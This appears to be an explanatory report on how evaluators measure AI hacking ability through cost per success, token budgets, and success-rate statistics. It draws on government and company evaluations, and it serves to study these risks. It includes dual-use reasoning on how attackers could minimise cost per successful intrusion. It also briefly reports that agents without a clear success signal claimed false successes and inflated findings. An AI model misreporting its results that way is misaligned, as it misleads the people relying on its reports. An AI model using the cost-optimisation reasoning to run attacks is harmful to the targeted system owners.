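# Cost, speed and scale as measures of AI offensive cyber capability

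## Background: the tasks, the agents and the token bill

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems without their owners' permission. Government institutes and AI companies now test this ability in large language models, which are programs that generate text, including commands and computer code. Most such tests report how often a model succeeds at a set of hacking tasks. That success rate is little help in judging whether anyone would bother to mount the attack, because a criminal also cares about cost, speed and scale: what a successful break-in costs, how long it takes and how many targets one person can work on at once. Understanding measures of these requires a few terms from computer security and some knowledge of how AI companies bill for the use of their models. The billing is easy to misunderstand, and in April 2026 a mistake about it led to a widely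 repeated price for an AI attack that was probably about thirty times too high.

### Flaws, exploits and intrusions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not intend, such as read a private file. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that takes advantage of the flaw. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows the flaw exists, often just by crashing the program. Turning one into an exploit that works reliably on a stranger's machine can take far more work, so the price per proof of concept and the price per working exploit measure different things.

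A zero-day is a vulnerability with no published fix. An n-day is a vulnerability that has already been disclosed, usually with a fix, and attackers can still use it against systems whose owners have not installed the fix.

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a system or network. It usually begins with a foothold on one machine, where the intruder has few rights, and spreads from there. Many companies manage their staff accounts and computers with Microsoft's Active Directory, which groups them into domains. Someone with domain administrator access controls practically every account and computer in the domain, so testers often consider a test complete once they gain it.

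### Agents, attempts and success rates

A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replies with, for example, a command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for the next reply. The model and harness together are called an agent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in coding agents, with the full history carried forward unchanged each round.

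A long conversation eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once. This length is measured in tokens, chunks of text each worth roughly three quarters of an English word. In the experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness had the model write a summary, which replaced the earlier turns. This technique, called compaction, lets an agent continue for tens of millions of tokens.

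An attempt, or run, is one agent working on one task or target until it succeeds or reaches its limit. Evaluators may limit steps, tokens, time or money, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI mostly limits tokens, and this limit is called the token budget. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

Evaluators repeat each task because the same agent can take a different route every time. Bai and colleagues found that total token use on a single coding task could differ by a factor of up to 30 between runs. AISI typically makes five attempts at a short task and ten at a long one, which is enough to separate a model that usually succeeds from one that never does, but not enough to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about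 7% to 65% (the exact 95% interval), and this uncertainty carries over to every cost figure that divides by a success rate.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and the range "The Last Ones"

Most laboratory results come from one of two settings. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Scoring is automatic because the agent either retrieves the flag or does not. AISI keeps a suite of 96 such tasks, in areas including web applications, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It sorts them into four levels, from tasks for people with a technical background and little security experience to tasks for experts with ten or more years in the field. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could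 complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released it only to selected organisations.

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion chains many together. To measure that, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 hosts (individual machines) spread over four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full network takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The score is the number of steps completed, so an incomplete attempt still yields data.

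The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in two ways. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The range also has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes only that a model that finishes the range can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone has given it access.

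Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, came next, averaging 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a review of AISI's published results, reports that by late July 2026 AISI counted five models that had finished the range at least once. Four were publicly released models with private weights, and the best of these finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The fifth, Kimi K3, has weights anyone can download and finished in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI did not name the four or say whether Mythos Preview, a restricted release, was one of them.

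### How providers charge for tokens

AI companies charge by the token, and output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which the model reads. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at $25 per million output tokens and $5 per million input tokens.

Agents use far more input tokens than output tokens, because the harness resends the entire conversation at every step. *Context Has a Price* (2026) notes that a token put into the prompt early "is paid again at every later turn". Suppose an agent starts from a prompt of 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 more. By the hundredth step the conversation holds 208,000 tokens, but the agent has taken in 10.9 million input tokens in total, because it has read the opening prompt 100 times, the first addition 99 times, and so on. Total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

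Providers soften this with prompt caching. They store the processed form of text the model has already read, and charge a reduced rate for reading it again. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets the rate at a tenth of the normal input price for most models, which for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 comes to $0.50 per million tokens. Storing text in the cache costs a quarter more than plain input, or $6.25 per million for five minutes' storage. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) accordingly separates four quantities that a careful bill must keep apart:

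cost = 5.00 × F + 6.25 × W + 0.50 × R + 25.00 × O

F is fresh input that never enters the cache, W is input written to the cache, R is input read back from it, and O is output, all in millions of tokens. The prices are those of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in dollars. In the hundred-step example, the input would cost $54.50 without caching. With caching, 208,000 tokens go into the cache once, the other 10.7 million are cached reads, and the input costs about $6.65.

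The cache discount applies only to the part of a prompt that exactly matches the start of an earlier one, so changing an early part of the conversation means paying full price for everything after it. Compaction makes such a change, so it adds a cost when it happens, but it shortens the prompt for all later steps.

### Why $12,500 became $85

AISI allowed each attempt at "The Last Ones" a budget of 100 million tokens. The day after AISI published the Mythos Preview results, Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, put the cost of that budget at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. He argued more broadly that security had become a spending contest, in which a defender must buy more tokens to find flaws than attackers will buy to exploit them. Crosley's first article on the subject repeated the price in its title, and Crosley has since withdrawn it.

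Crosley points out that $12,500 for 100 million tokens is $125 per million, Mythos Preview's list price for output. Anthropic charged $25 per million for input. Breunig's calculation therefore treats every token in the budget as output, but McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, state that the 100 million covers input, output and reasoning tokens. A month earlier, AISI had also hinted at the true scale of the cost when it reported that capture-the-flag attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

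The direct correction came in July, when AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85, at advertised prices, for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

That figure reveals a good deal about the tokens. $85 for 100 million is $0.85 per million, about a sixth of what Anthropic charges for fresh input to these models. Only cached reads, at $0.50, are cheaper than the average. Fresh input is the cheapest kind of token that is not a cached read, so the largest share of such tokens that the bill can accommodate is the f that solves

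0.50 × (1 − f) + 5.00 × f = 0.85

which gives f = 7.8%. At least 92% of the tokens were therefore cached reads. By the same reasoning output cannot have exceeded 1.4% of the total, and the real share must have been lower, since new material has to enter the conversation at some price. If AISI had somehow paid the half-price rate that Anthropic offers for non-urgent batches of requests, the minimum share of cached reads would still be 73%.

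AISI did not publish the breakdown. The following quantities are invented, but they respect those limits and add up to the reported price:

| Kind of token | Millions of tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input, read again | 96.2 | $0.50 | $48.10 |
| New input, written to the cache | 3.1 | $6.25 | $19.38 |
| Output | 0.7 | $25.00 | $17.50 |
| Total | 100.0 | | $84.98 |

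Measurements of coding agents suggest that such a mix is ordinary. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports on an organisation whose agents sent 15.31 billion input tokens to Claude Opus and received 20.2 million output tokens. Cached reads made up 99.3% of the input, and caching cut the bill by 88.6% against the nominal input price. Input also accounted for most of the cost in the coding tasks that Bai and colleagues studied, even with caching. Hacking differs from programming, but the same agent loop produces the repeated input in both.

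The $12,500 and the $85 also refer to different models. Mythos Preview's list prices of $25 and $125 are five times those of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The next table shows the cost of 100 million tokens for four assumed token mixes (rows) at different list prices (columns).

| What the 100 million tokens are | Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| All output | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| All fresh input | $500 | $2,500 |
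| The mix behind AISI's $85 | $85 | about $425 |
| All cached reads | $50 | $250 |

The gap between $12,500 and $85 is a factor of about 147. Part of that gap is real, because Mythos Preview's prices are 5 times the other model's. The remaining factor of about 29 is an error that comes from counting re-read text as if the model had written it.

The $425 is an estimate. It assumes that Anthropic discounted cached reads of Mythos Preview by the usual 90%, and that Mythos Preview used the same mix of token types as the Opus models. A model that reasons longer before each command would cost more, because each million tokens that moves from cached reads to output adds $122.50 at these prices. An attempt that succeeds early would cost less, because it stops before using the whole budget. For an attempt to cost much more than $1,300, Mythos Preview would have had to write about 8 million tokens,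 some eleven times the figure in the illustrative bill.

The size of a token budget is also a poor guide to cost when the models differ. For Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same line, Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the Opus 4.6 prices. But it charges only $0.25 per million tokens read from cache, so the illustrative mix above would cost about $98 on Mythos 5.1, only 15% more than on Opus 4.6.

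The $85 paid for a failed attempt. None of the models whose range runs AISI priced in July finished "The Last Ones", as Crosley notes, and AISI has published no price for a run by a model that did. The cost per successful attack is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

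## Expected cost per success

Irregular, a company that tests AI models, proposed "Expected Cost per Success" in December 2025. It works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), so it has a commercial interest in how the industry measures models. However, the argument in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* is simple arithmetic that anyone can check. If a model solves a challenge in 1% of its runs and each run costs $1, an attacker who keeps trying will spend $100 on average to succeed once. Many criminals can afford that, even though a 1% success rate suggests the model can barely do the task.

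Irregular thinks people misread low success rates because they think of human exams, where someone who fails 99 times out of 100 probably doesn't know the material. A model may be able to do the task but manage it only occasionally, in which case the main obstacle is the price of trying again. A price cut can therefore matter as much as a gain in skill. If a new model is no more capable than the last but 100 times cheaper to run, an attack that cost $100,000 now costs $1,000.

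The argument assumes that the attacker can try many targets, or the same target many times, and suffers little when an attempt fails. Irregular doesn't apply it to a state agency's operation against one closely watched system, where a single failure can alert the defenders.

### The formula

Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, c_s the average cost of a successful attempt and c_f the average cost of a failed one. The average cost of an attempt is then

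c = p × c_s + (1 − p) × c_f

Let E be the amount an attacker can expect to spend up to and including the first success. The first attempt costs c on average. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with E still to spend. Therefore

E = c + (1 − p) × E

which gives E = c / p. Writing c out in full gives the same quantity in another form:

E = c_s + c_f × (1 − p) / p

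If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker pays for one success and for the failures before it, which average (1 − p)/p. At p = 1%, that is 99 failures. Irregular divides total cost by the number of successes, which estimates the expected cost per success, E. If n attempts produce k successes, this equals the average cost per attempt divided by the measured success rate, k/n.

The derivation requires that p is the same for every attempt, that earlier failures don't affect later attempts, and that the attacker can recognise a success. Real tests often violate the first two conditions, and real attacks can violate all three.

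Even when the conditions hold, the average conceals a wide spread. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Irregular's example of 1% at $1 a run, this gives:

| Attempts, and dollars spent | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 299 | 95% |

Half of all attackers would succeed after spending $69 or less, but more than a third would still have no success after spending $100. To be 95% sure of a success, an attacker needs a budget of about $300, roughly three times the expected cost. This ratio holds whenever p is small. The difference matters most to someone who wants a single success. Over 100 successes against equally difficult targets, the variation mostly averages out, and the expected cost is $10,000 with a standard deviation of about $1,000.

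### Irregular's two challenges

Irregular illustrated the measure with results from an unnamed leading model on two of its own challenges. One involved software that misused a cryptographic scheme. The other required the model to move between machines in a network and exploit a publicly known vulnerability. The table adds two rows for the failed runs, calculated from Irregular's figures using the formula above.

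| | Cryptography challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost of a run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Average cost of a failed run (calculated) | $3.83 | $41.61 |
| Expected failures per success (calculated) | 57.8 | 23.0 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | about $965 |

In the network challenge, an attacker would expect 23 failures at $41.61 each, or about $959, and then one success at $7.15. An estimate based only on successful runs would be about $7, which is too low by a factor of about 135 because it leaves out the failures, where the attacker spends 99% of the money. Using the median successful run would have the same problem. The error grows as the task gets harder, because the expected number of failures rises from 24 at a 4% success rate to 249 at 0.4%, while the cost of a successful run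 may stay about the same.

Successful runs stop early, while failed ones often continue to the limit. Irregular set that limit at 100 iterations in the cryptography challenge and 1,000 in the network challenge, which is partly why failures cost so much more in the network challenge. The $965 is therefore the cost of this attack with this model at this cutoff, and an attacker who gave up sooner on failing runs might pay less.

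Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as "practically solved" when a small success rate still results in a manageable cost. An ordinary criminal could afford both sums, so the conclusion is reasonable for targets like the ones in the test. However, the test may not have measured those sums precisely.

### A handful of successes, or none

Irregular doesn't report how many times it ran each challenge, but it says evaluators typically make a few dozen or a hundred runs. One success in 24 runs and four in 96 both give a success rate of 4.17%, almost exactly the rate in the network challenge, so comparing them shows how much the number of runs matters. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for the success rate. The costs come from the formula, with the run costs of the network challenge held fixed.

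| Hypothetical result | Range for the true success rate | Range for the cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 24 runs | 0.1% to 21% | $160 to $39,000 |
| 4 successes in 96 runs | 1.1% to 10% | $370 to $3,600 |

An estimate of $965 based on one success shows little more than that the attack is possible, while the same estimate based on four successes gives roughly the right order of magnitude. The true cost can also be above the estimate by far more dollars than it can be below it.

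When every run fails, the formula is undefined because it divides by zero, but the failures still suggest a minimum for the cost per success. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n straight failures, p is probably below 3/n, and the cost per success is probably above c ÷ (3/n), or nc/3. Since nc is the total spent so far, the cost per success is probably at least a third of that total.

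Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. By this rule, a success probably costs more than about $3,300 on the first task and more than 67 cents on the second. Irregular is therefore right to ask evaluators to state how much they spent on unsolved tasks.

It is less convincing when it treats zero successes as a likely limit on what the model can do. A task with a true success rate of 0.5% would produce no successes in 100 runs about 61% of the time. At $1 a run, that task costs $200 per success, less than the cryptography challenge that Irregular counts as practically solved.

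Common statistical software can make this problem worse. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the observed results. If every result was a failure, it can only draw failures, so it gives an interval of exactly zero. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly warns that its intervals can be too narrow when a model's success rate on a problem is close to 0% or 100%.

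### Failures with a common cause

A measured success rate of 1% can mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of success whatever the target, or that every attempt succeeds against one target in 100 and none succeeds against the other 99. At $1 an attempt, an attacker who tries each target once and doesn't care which of them falls spends an average of $100 per success in both cases. An attacker who wants one particular target also spends $100 on average in the first case, but in the second has a 99% chance of never succeeding, however much they spend.

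Results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 are between the two. Anthropic used CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model receives a description of a known vulnerability and the program's code, and has to produce an input that crashes the program. With one trial per task and a limit of $2 a trial, the model succeeded on 28.9% of tasks, so a success cost at most about $7 on average. Anthropic then gave the model thirty trials at each task without the $2 limit, at about $45 per task, and it succeeded on 66.7%. If each trial had the same 28.9% chance on every task, thirty trials would leave only about one task in 28,000 unsolved. The $7 average therefore doesn't mean that $7, or even $45, will buy a success on any given program.

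Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* gives some examples of why failures repeat. Wiz, which sells security products, and Irregular built ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. All three models solved the same nine challenges. The expected cost per success was under $1 for six of these and between $1 and $10 for the other three.

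On those three challenges, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, and the companies estimate that four or five runs are likely to be enough. That is a little optimistic at the low end, because at a 30% success rate five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success, and an attacker needs nine runs for 95%. In one of the challenges, success depended on whether the agent happened to include the name of an exposed folder in its list of guesses. Repeated runs help there because the agent makes a new list each time.

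New runs did not solve the tenth challenge, which required looking for leaked credentials in the site owner's public code on another website. No agent in any run looked there. By the 3/n rule, the success rate of these agents, with these instructions, is probably low. The rule does not predict what would happen if someone added one line to the instructions.

Model refusals can distort the figures even more. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran a range of models three times on each of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of $2.10 per run for most of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to be the best value, at 42 cents per solved challenge. But it succeeded in only 11 of 117 runs and refused the other 106, which cost very little because a refusal ends a run almost immediately. An attacker couldn't get more successes at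 42 cents each by repeating the refused tasks, since the model would probably refuse most of them again.

Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test after OpenAI verified their account, and the same model succeeded in 87.2% of runs. They caution that other things may have changed between the two dates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs, at a total cost of $1.64. The rule for zero successes gives a lower bound of 55 cents on its cost per success, which is correct but not useful.

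Even without refusals, three runs of one challenge give less information than one run each of three challenges. Kassianik and colleagues account for this by resampling whole challenges, not single runs, in their bootstrap. DeepSeek v4 Pro succeeded in 43.9% of its 114 scored runs, and their method gives a 95% interval of 30% to 58%. Treating the runs as independent would give roughly 35% to 53%. The widths of these intervals suggest that the 114 runs give about as much information as 48 independent runs.

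### Averages over unlike tasks

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two tasks, at $1 an attempt. It succeeds 50 times at the easy task and once at the hard one. Dividing the total cost by the total number of successes gives $200 / 51, or about $3.90. Averaging the two tasks' costs per success, $2 and $100, gives $51. An attacker who splits attempts equally between the tasks, and doesn't mind that nearly all the successes are on the easy one, pays about $3.90 per success. Someone who must complete a task drawn at random from the two should expect to pay $51.

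When evaluators average the cost per success across challenges, they leave out unsolved challenges, which have no cost per success. OpenAI published the averages that Irregular measured for GPT-5.2: $10.80 per success in vulnerability research and exploitation, $3.70 in simulated network attacks and $12.90 in evading detection. These cover only the challenges that the model solved. Such an average can make a better model look worse. If an old model solves nine challenges at $5 each, its average is $5. If a new one solves the same nine at $4 each and a tenth at $500, its average is about $54, although it is better on every challenge.

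The unit of success also varies. Kassianik and colleagues divide the cost of all three rounds of runs by the number of challenges solved out of 39, while Irregular would divide by the number of successful runs. The use of all three rounds has to be inferred from Kassianik and colleagues' figures. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $94.58 in total, more than the $81.90 that one round of 39 runs could cost under the limit of $2.10 per run. Their $3.18 per solved challenge for that model is therefore about $1.06 per successful run, and their other prices also need to be divided by three to be comparable with Irregular's.

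### What the figure leaves out

Irregular lists four limits of its measure. Costs differ between attackers. A skilled group that has already built good tools may pay less per attempt than a laboratory, while a novice who can't reproduce the laboratory's harness will pay more. Prices also change, so a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and Irregular suggests that evaluators either repeat their tests or publish token counts alongside dollar costs. Some attackers care more about avoiding detection than about money. Live systems also usually have defences that test environments lack, and these can make success both rarer and more expensive.

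These limits can make the estimated cost too high or too low. Irregular advises evaluators to include a margin of safety, because attackers may have better or cheaper agents than those tested.

Tokens are also only part of the cost of an operation. Wiz Research and Irregular note that their figures exclude the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to work with it. If these fixed costs total F dollars and the attacker succeeds N times, they add F/N to the cost of each success. A hypothetical F of $20,000 would add $20 to each of 1,000 successes, but $2,000 to each of ten, more than twice the $965 of the network challenge.

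Finding the target costs money too. When Wiz and Irregular pointed the agents at the domain hosting all ten websites rather than at a particular one, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much and the agents no longer solved all nine challenges. The flag also let the agents know exactly when they had succeeded. The companies found that without one, agents reported false successes and exaggerated minor findings, which an attacker would have to pay for a person or another model to sort out.

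### Who reports it

In its proposal, Irregular complained that system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model, rarely mentioned cost. It named two exceptions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the average cost of a CyberGym trial in the thirty-trial test, $1.53, and the average for successful trials, $0.81, but doesn't use them with a per-trial success rate to calculate the cost per success. The GPT-5.2 card defines the measure as Irregular does and reports the three averages above, on the assumption that GPT-5.2 costs the same to use as GPT-5.

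The practice did not become routine. In its later card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published only Irregular's success rates, which ranged from 53% for evasion to 86% for network attacks. Irregular has since described cost per success in words, without dollar amounts. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the average cost for GPT-5.6 Sol was similar to or slightly higher than for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not. Without the dollar amounts or the list of tasks behind the average, a reader can't tell whether the newer model is more expensive on the same tasks or only solved a harder one.

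AISI has also adopted the measure in its joint work with Irregular on token budgets. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 iterations cost under $1 on average for its easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several budgets, because a single budget can make an attack look more expensive than it needs to be.

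## Success as a function of the token budget

If an evaluator stops every attempt at 2 million tokens, an agent that needs 20 million will fail every time, just like an agent that could never do the task. AISI advises calculating the cost per success at several budgets, based on experiments in which it raised the limit far beyond the usual one and counted how many more attempts succeeded.

### The capability curve

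A capability curve plots the success rate against the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues build it from one batch of long attempts, noting how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task. The success rate at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens / all attempts

A batch of runs with a limit of 50 million tokens therefore gives the whole curve up to 50 million, without repeating the test at each smaller budget. This assumes the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller limit. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, points out that an agent expecting a certain budget may plan around it. In that case, separate runs at each budget could produce a different curve.

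A curve built this way can only rise or stay flat. If it is still rising at the token limit, more tokens would probably have produced more successes, so (sampling error aside) the score is a lower bound on what the model can do with that harness. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the limit by comparing the success rates at the full budget and at half of it. They count a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as continued growth. By that standard, all ten models they examined on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million, while Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

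### What larger budgets added

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular each reported running part of their private test sets on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent loop. The newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have suggested that the models couldn't solve them. The average run still cost only about $10. AISI cautions that it can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the models rather than the harness.

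The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain this pattern at the level of individual tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies fairly little from run to run, so the success rate on that task rises steeply over a narrow range of budgets. That range differs between tasks, so the average over many tasks is a smooth curve. They also found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but did not predict well which new tasks the next model would solve. The full evaluation needed five runs on each of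 107 tasks at 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in total.

Longer attacks show a similar pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On "The Last Ones" and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The operator can get this gain without extra skill by raising the limit. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones" at 10 million tokens. A gain of 59% would bring it to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for this model.

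Counting steps makes these attacks look closer to completion than they were. The best single run completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that AISI then estimated an expert would need for the full attack. AISI has since raised that estimate to about 20 hours.

### Budgets and time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the time a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI mostly uses a rate of 80%. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

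In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the time horizon at the frontier rises from roughly 2 to 14 hours when the token budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the models included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

The budget also affects how fast AI cyber capability appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper than that would double them about every 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefit more from a larger budget mainly because they can solve harder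 tasks and solve them more consistently. On capture-the-flag tasks, these models also use fewer output tokens. However, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

A small budget hides these gains because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the tokens used with the time a human would need. The relationship is a power law:

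tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. When token use rises, agents may be doing larger tasks or using more tokens on tasks of the same size, and Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing the two. AISI's power law describes larger tasks. With an exponent of 1 or less, the tokens needed per hour of human work stay level or fall as tasks get longer.

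Tokens are not the only constraint, though. If they were, a budget 20 times larger would allow tasks 20 to 72 times as long under this power law, but AISI's estimated horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. This is probably because the power law uses the success that took the fewest tokens by any model, whereas a horizon requires one model to succeed 80% of the time.

The figure of 14 hours is uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took a human 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is an extrapolation. AISI said then that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in every attempt. AISI keeps the low limit in its long-running series to compare models over time, so the series understates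 what the models can do.

### Why the cost per success falls and then rises

Let S be the success rate at a given budget, T the average number of tokens an attempt uses at that budget, and T/S the number of tokens per success. Raising the limit slightly costs extra only for the attempts that are still running, a share of 1 − S if every failed attempt runs to its limit. It adds successes at a rate S′, the slope of the capability curve. Tokens per success therefore fall as long as

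(1 − S) / S′ < T / S

The average cost per success falls as long as each extra success costs less than the average so far. At a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so the first successes bring the average down quickly. As the budget grows, the model has made a fatal error or reached a problem it can't solve in more and more of the attempts still running, and the average rises again. AISI and Irregular both found this U shape on difficult challenges, and AISI recommends looking for the low point.

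AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, each success would take an average of 2 / 0.05 = 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 50 / 0.30 ≈ 167 million at the larger one. The success rate would rise sixfold, but each success would take about four times as many tokens.

The estimate of 167 million tokens per success is too high because successful attempts stop early. If every failure used all 50 million tokens, failures alone would average 0.70 × 50 = 35 million tokens per attempt, or 117 million per success. The true figure would then lie between 117 and 167 million, though it could be lower if some failed attempts also end early. Early stopping by successful attempts lowers the 40 million estimate much less, because only 5% of those attempts succeed.

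The next table interpolates between AISI's two data points, with the success rate rising 5.4 percentage points at each doubling of the token budget. The values in between are invented, and every failed attempt is assumed to use its full budget.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Average tokens used per attempt | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1.0% | 1.2 million | 116 million |
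| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 1.5 million | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5.0% | 2.0 million | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8.2% | 2.9 million | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 8.9 million | 51 million |
| 20 million | 22.9% | 16.9 million | 74 million |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 38.8 million | 129 million |

On this curve, the number of tokens used per success is lowest at a budget of about 3 million tokens. Testing only at 50 million would overstate this minimum by a factor of 3.6, and testing only at 3 million would miss nearly three quarters of the successes available at 50 million. The dollar cost per success is probably lowest at a somewhat larger budget, because tokens cost more at the start of an attempt, when the agent has little cached text to reread. In the hundred-step example from the background section, input costs about $1.35 per million tokens over the first ten steps and $0.61 over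 all hundred.

Kassianik and colleagues provide real figures for the rising side of the U. They took the completed runs of DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench, which had a limit of $2.10 per run, and recalculated the results for a limit of $0.80. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4% and the cost per successful run from 34 to 48 cents. The 12 additional successes cost $18.45 in total, or about $1.54 each, which is 4.5 times the average at the lower limit. An attacker with plenty of similar targets would do better to stop at $0.80 and move on to another target.

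### One long attempt or several short ones

An attacker with one particular target must choose between spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt and splitting them among several short ones. Jorgensen and colleagues' finding about individual tasks helps with this choice. Suppose that half of all attempts at a task would succeed within 20 million tokens, that the logarithm of the tokens needed follows a normal distribution, and that the attacker has 50 million tokens to spend.

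| Range containing about two thirds of successes | One attempt of 50 million | Ten attempts of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 30 million tokens | 99% | 0.3% |
| 4 to 100 million tokens | 72% | 88% |

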